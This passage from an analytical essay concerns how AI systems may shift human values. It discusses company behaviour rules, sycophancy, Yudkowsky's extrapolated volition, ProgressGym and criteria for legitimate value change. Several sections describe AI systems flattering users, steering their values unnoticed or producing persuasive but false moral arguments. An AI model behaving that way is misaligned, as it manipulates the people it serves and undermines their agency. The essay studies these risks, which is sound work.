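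An AI's memory would also affect how closely it followed drifting human values. Suppose people approve of some kind of advice in 20 per cent of 1,000 cases, then change their minds and approve of it in 60 per cent of the next 1,000. An AI that counts every case equally will estimate their approval at 40 per cent. Because this estimate partly reflects what people used to think, it slows down any loop in which AI and people influence each other. It also makes the AI slow to adapt to a change that people have good reasons for, much like the slow-learning assistants in the model by Tomašev and colleagues.

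Brennan and colleagues recommend that people keep deciding which agents get copied after a company releases them. This would keep AI aligned with people's current preferences, but it would not stop AI from changing those preferences. Their model takes people's judgements as given, and they acknowledge that it leaves out agents that change the criteria people use to judge them. They also note that socialisation leads an AI towards what its environment rewards, which may not be what people ought to value.

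### What the companies' rules say about influence

Developers could fix some rules for an AI's conduct in advance, regardless of what raters reward. Brennan and colleagues favour this where people are sure what is right and a violation would be seriously harmful. The two best-known sets of company rules include such restrictions on influencing users.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's set of rules for its models. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 rests on five values, with faithfulness to human intent first among them. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In an earlier version, OpenAI told its models not to steer users with an agenda. OpenAI has also said it intends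 to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the old and new versions of the Model Spec similar in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI accepts that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and is looking for better ways to train them.

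Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. A third-party summary, also called *Claude’s Constitution*, lists being "non-manipulative" among its principles of honesty.

If models followed these rules, they would not secretly promote their own values or cultivate tastes that kept people watching. That would address the video app, and also the AI in Grace's example that spreads a liking for red stripes, at least if it hid its purpose. The rules help less with Alice, because faithfulness to human intent does not settle which of her two requests to follow, and people could reasonably disagree about which choice respects her agency.

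### Influence that nobody intends

Restraint is much less effective against unintended influence. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value, but people's priorities still shifted for a few minutes. Even a chatbot not designed to persuade raises some considerations and leaves out others, so it cannot avoid having some effect.

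Users also ask to be influenced, as they did when they asked Claude for moral verdicts. Complying may look like doing what they intend. Anthropic concludes that its models need to be less sycophantic, but that users will also have to learn to recognise when they are giving up their own judgement. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* similarly argues that constant agreement in long conversations can change users' views, despite what the constitution says.

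A slight influence repeated across many users is also hard to detect. If a chatbot slightly favoured ambition whenever someone asked about a career, each answer could be honest and sensible, and a reviewer who read a hundred of them would find no broken rule. The tendency would show up only in a comparison of thousands of users over months. Anthropic says its current safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

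Companies could look for such effects by running the kind of randomised trial suggested earlier, with assistants that lean in different directions. They could also ask users to rate personal advice again a month later, after living with the results. Later ratings would reveal more regrets than immediate ones but still miss people who had come to share the AI's view and were content with it.

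## Alignment to the preferences people would have on reflection

People who are content with a value they picked up from a chatbot might reject it if they thought about it long enough. Some researchers therefore want to align AI with extrapolated preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and reasoned better.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

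For humanity as a whole, a very capable AI would work out what people would want if four things were true:

- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. The history of his mind shows that he simply hates Steve, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. His volition would not include the murder.
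- They had grown up further together. People form their values in company, so the AI would also have to predict how they would influence one another.

Yudkowsky would start with the roughly six billion people alive at the time. When a reader asked whether the AI would extend trends in human history, Yudkowsky answered that he meant a detailed model of each person's mind, given more knowledge and many more years to think.

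The AI would then look for coherence, or strong agreement among the extrapolated wishes. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of people could block a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. The AI would also consider how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes were ("spread"), how far they contradicted themselves ("muddle"), and how hard it would be to explain them to the person today ("distance"). If the wishes were too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open or shut down. Yudkowsky was unsure which of these rules belonged in the first version, and he wanted people's extrapolated wishes to be able to replace the whole procedure.

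He gives two reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. Hatreds tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who cared about everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But he accepts that humanity might want nothing coherent, or that most people's extrapolated wishes might be selfish.

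### How reflection could remove drift

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells parents that children from strict homes live longer, and they come to value obedience more. Learning the truth could reverse the change. Thinking for longer could also remove temporary influences, such as the shift towards personal focus that Rahman and colleagues found, which faded within minutes. Yudkowsky's procedure also lets people choose which of their desires count. Someone who learned that an app had cultivated her taste for gossip to keep her watching could ask the AI to ignore it.

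Some invented numbers show how well this might work. Suppose that AI has moved a person's values by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that each round of reflection halves the deviation. After n rounds, what remains is

0.2 × (1/2)ⁿ

That is 0.1 after one round and about 0.006 after five. Developers could then start from people who had used chatbots for years and reach almost the same result as if nobody had used them.

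The calculation assumes that reflection always leads people back to the same values. This is most plausible when the drift depends on a mistake. But a man who has come to care more about ambition and less about his family may have all his facts right, and it isn't obvious that more knowledge would change him back.

### When reflection has more than one end point

Suppose instead that reflection can end at either 0 or 1, and that each round halves a person's distance to the nearer one. Someone who starts at 0.45 reaches about 0.01 after five rounds. If AI first moves the same person to 0.55, they reach about 0.99. The drift of 0.1 is half the size of the one in the last example, but it grows into a difference of 0.97.

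The conclusions people reach through moral reflection could depend on small differences in their starting views. A student who leans slightly towards putting her family first might read books that defend that view and make friends who share it, which would make the next argument for it more convincing. If she had leaned slightly the other way, she might have become equally sure that she owed strangers as much as her family.

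Yudkowsky writes that different versions of his procedure might lead to different stable results, and that he would accept any of them if it gave people a good place to live. Later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes combining all the "reflective equilibria" that humanity could reach and looking for what has the most coherent support among them. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's principles and judgements no longer conflict.

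He also points out that something as small as a bird chirping outside a programmer's window could change humanity's future, so nobody can remove every accidental influence. But accidents push different people in different directions, while a widely used AI could push most of them the same way.

The effect of value drift on what people would prefer on reflection depends on whether they reflect alone or together. Suppose their values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and reflection moves people to the nearer end. If each person reflects alone, an upward drift of 0.1 sends 60 per cent of them to the upper end instead of 50 per cent. If they reflect together and the group's average determines where they all end up, the same drift could change the outcome for everyone.

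The coherence requirement gives some protection. If half the population is heading for each end point, their wishes conflict and the AI should hold back. It should also hold back with a person at 0.52, because small accidents could send her to either one. But once AI has moved her to 0.7, nearly all her possible futures lead to the upper end point, and her wishes look predictable. If AI has moved most other people too, their wishes will also agree. The procedure could then produce a result that reflects AI's influence but is taken for humanity's considered view.

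### Reflecting with AI's help

People's values can also drift while they reflect. They may ask AI for facts and arguments as they think, and some proposed moral advisors are meant to provide them. Nobody can yet model minds as closely as Yudkowsky's proposal requires, so a developer who wanted extrapolated preferences today would probably have to ask an AI to predict them. The predictions could reflect the AI's own values.

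A small change to the first calculation shows the effect. Suppose that each round of reflection still halves the deviation d, but the AI's help adds a push of 0.05 in one direction:

new d = d/2 + 0.05

The deviation now settles at 0.1. After five rounds, someone who starts at 0.2 is at about 0.103, and someone who starts at zero is at about 0.097. Choosing people whom AI has never influenced would make almost no difference, because the reflection would influence them anyway.

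Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, explains in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* how this could happen even if the AI sincerely tried to help. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and on "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai expects human values to have similar weaknesses. AI might give people so much power, or put them in such strange situations, that their moral development could not keep up. While trying to find out what people most want, it might find what they are least able to resist, with effects like a stronger form of video game addiction. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because people asked for arguments.

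Critics reply that people can check their intuitions against explicit reasoning, and that this has served them well in situations very unlike those their ancestors faced. Dai agrees that this check often works against human persuaders but doubts that it would work against much more capable ones.

The other problem Dai raises is deliberate manipulation. An AI trying to change someone's values can easily measure its success by checking whether the person has accepted the new ones, but an AI trying to protect that person has the much harder task of telling manipulation from useful discussion. Blocking all outside contact would also keep out arguments the person needed to hear. People with simple, fixed values could accept that loss, but people who are unsure what is right could not, so those most willing to reflect would be the easiest to manipulate.

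Dai has suggested letting idealised people do the reflecting. They would be computer simulations of people living together in a safe and familiar environment, out of reach of manipulators. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would learn from real people and check its conclusions once it could run the simulation. This would protect the process of reflection, but it wouldn't remove any drift that had happened before the simulation began.

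Wei Dai thinks a full solution needs an account of the right way to reflect on values, convincing enough for everyone to accept. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai doubts that people can deal with all the risks that remain even if AI never takes over, unless they first pause AI development for perhaps several decades.

### Reflection and status

Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that people would use extra knowledge and time to improve their values. Dai fears that only a small minority, including moral philosophers, think about morality this way. For most people, in Dai's view, morality is largely a competition for status. They adopt the values that earn respect in their group, and they rarely discuss this because admitting it would lose them respect.

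If so, giving people more time together might produce more competition and little improvement. Given a thousand years to reflect, people in a town where giving to charity earns respect might come to understand what their gifts achieve, or they might compete to make ever more impressive gifts. The second outcome resembles Boyd and Richerson's runaway case, in which people copy an ideal along with a trait.

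AI could take part in this competition in two ways. Dai worries that people might use AI advisers to look virtuous. If AI itself had prestige, people might also gain respect by agreeing with it. Yudkowsky's condition that people become more like the people they wish they were would then offer little protection, because AI would have influenced who they wished to be.

One of Dai's critics argues that people's real values are largely genetic and hardly change, and that status affects only the values they profess. If so, a procedure that could separate people's real values from their professed ones would also filter out AI's influence. But the evidence from cultural evolution suggests that people absorb values from those around them. A teenager who starts recycling to impress her friends may still recycle at 50, when nobody is watching.

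### Where to start

Developers could try to avoid drift by choosing a different starting population. Yudkowsky's choice, everyone alive when the procedure runs, gives a say to all the people the result will affect. But it also includes any changes AI has already made to their values.

An alternative is to start with people as they were in 2021, just before chatbots became common. Their mistakes would matter less than in ordinary training, because the extrapolated people could still learn and change their minds. But surveys from that time recorded answers to only a few questions, far less information about each mind than Yudkowsky's procedure would need. Nobody born since would have a say, and social media algorithms had already influenced many of the people who would.

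Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, use a much longer span of history. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train two language models for each of nine centuries, to stand in for people of the time. In the texts, concern with religion peaks in the 16th century, during the Reformation, and falls sharply after the 17th.

Qiu and colleagues set alignment methods three tasks: keeping up with changing values, predicting later ones, and managing the loop in which people and AI influence each other. In the last task, they trained the stand-ins for people on the AI's answers and measured how close the stand-ins' values came to those of later centuries. They compared methods that only realign the AI in each century with methods that forecast the next values from past changes.

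| Method | Predicting later values | Managing the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Realigning in each century | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Best forecasting method for each task | 31.3 | 39.0 |

Higher scores are better, and all four come from the same training technique. Realigning with another technique gave a score of 38.6 on the loop, so the choice of technique mattered almost as much as forecasting. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory. Nearly all the texts are in English, and the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

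Forecasting can also magnify drift. A straight-line forecast adds the latest change to the latest value, so if support for a practice rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the forecast is 0.7. If AI caused the whole rise, aligning the next system with the forecast would turn a drift of 0.1 into one of 0.2. The scoring also treats values as better the more they resemble those of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues do not assume in advance which direction is progress, so their method would count any lasting change as progress, even a harmful one.

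*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes starting alignment from what nearly all humans, past, present and future, can agree on because of how they evolved. This starting point hardly depends on culture.

| Starting point | What it protects | What it freezes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive when the procedure runs | The say of the people it will affect, and what they have recently learned | It freezes little, but includes any drift that AI has already caused |
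| People just before chatbots | Values that people formed without chatbots | The starting assumptions of one period, and everyone born later |
| Centuries of writing | Some independence from any one generation | The direction of past change, as mostly English-language authors recorded it |
| Evolved human tendencies | Values that cultural drift can hardly reach | Most of what people have learned through culture |

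Developers could run the procedure from several starting points and act only where the results agreed. If people from 2021 and people from 2035 would both come to reject some practice on reflection, drift between those years probably doesn't explain the rejection. If they would disagree, developers would know to leave that question open. Developers would have to choose the starting points in advance, because otherwise they could keep trying new ones until they got a result they liked. Yudkowsky compares this to gerrymandering and would allow about three attempts.

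### Which changes are legitimate

When extrapolations from different years disagree, the cause might be AI's influence or real moral learning. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges a change's legitimacy by how it came about, not by whether the new values are better.

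Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert with a friend who loves the music, but he suspects he is missing something, so he listens for several weeks until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches more and more videos about jazz because a recommendation system keeps suggesting them. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, with Finley's somewhere in between. The main difference is how much each person directed the change and could have stopped it.

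L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience shows why people can't simply ask whether a change would be good for them. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't fully know what being a parent is like, and becoming one may change what they care about. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* contrasts adopting a child, which may change how you judge the decision to adopt, with taking an umbrella on a walk, which won't change how much you mind getting wet.

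### A person who admires an AI

Four criteria could help distinguish learning from manipulation: whether the person can assess the reasons for the change in their values, whether they are free to leave, whether they have heard rival views, and whether they approve of the change before and after it happens.

A hypothetical accountant, Leila, admires an AI for its scientific discoveries. After a year of conversations with it, she comes to share its view that she owes strangers as much as her relatives. She stops paying for her nephew's music lessons and gives the money to charity.

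Leila can assess the reasons if she can explain the argument and would find it just as convincing from someone she had never heard of. Researchers could test whether the source matters by showing other people the same argument attributed to different sources. Leila may pass this test for her views on charity but fail it for another view she took from the AI, such as its low opinion of religious ceremonies, if all she can say is that such a clever system must be right. Even a good explanation is not conclusive, because the false arguments that concern Dai survive careful thought.

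Freedom to leave is closest to Ammann's own test. Leila can close the app whenever she likes, whereas Elsa could not easily leave the cult. But if Leila's employer and friends all use the same AI, she will keep encountering its views. She also has no wish to leave now that she shares its values, so her staying proves little. A few months away from the AI would be more informative, because any part of the change in her values that depended on constant contact would have time to fade.

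To satisfy the third criterion, Leila should have heard the best case for putting relatives first, ideally from someone who believes it. Asking a different chatbot may not be enough if most chatbots favour the same values. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a related test, in which simulated users face a choice between a very unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, and a conventional benefit, such as money. It checks whether the assistant helps them follow their value or steers them towards the benefit. An assistant could pass by respecting the values Leila already had, without ever telling her about others.

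Leila now approves of the change. Sharma and colleagues relied partly on this kind of approval in their instructions for classifying conversations with Claude. A change did not count as distortion if the user had reflected on the AI's view and felt that their new view truly represented their values. This rule rightly allows people to learn from AI, but under it Leila's change would not count as distortion even if her admiration was the main cause.

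Requiring her approval beforehand would be stricter, and often too strict. The old Leila might have been appalled by what she would later do to her nephew. Yudkowsky points out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, so requiring their approval would have blocked a change that few people now regret. The same difficulty applies to his "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome of the procedure and could only accept or reject it. It would be better to ask the old Leila about the process, such as whether she was willing to let a year of conversations with a famous AI change her mind about her family.

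Leila could meet all four criteria, and so could ten million other people who talked to the same AI. If they all adopted the AI's view of what people owe to strangers after hearing the same arguments from it, their agreement would support that view much less than you would expect from their numbers. Their agreement might be strong support if they had reached the view through many advisers with different values.
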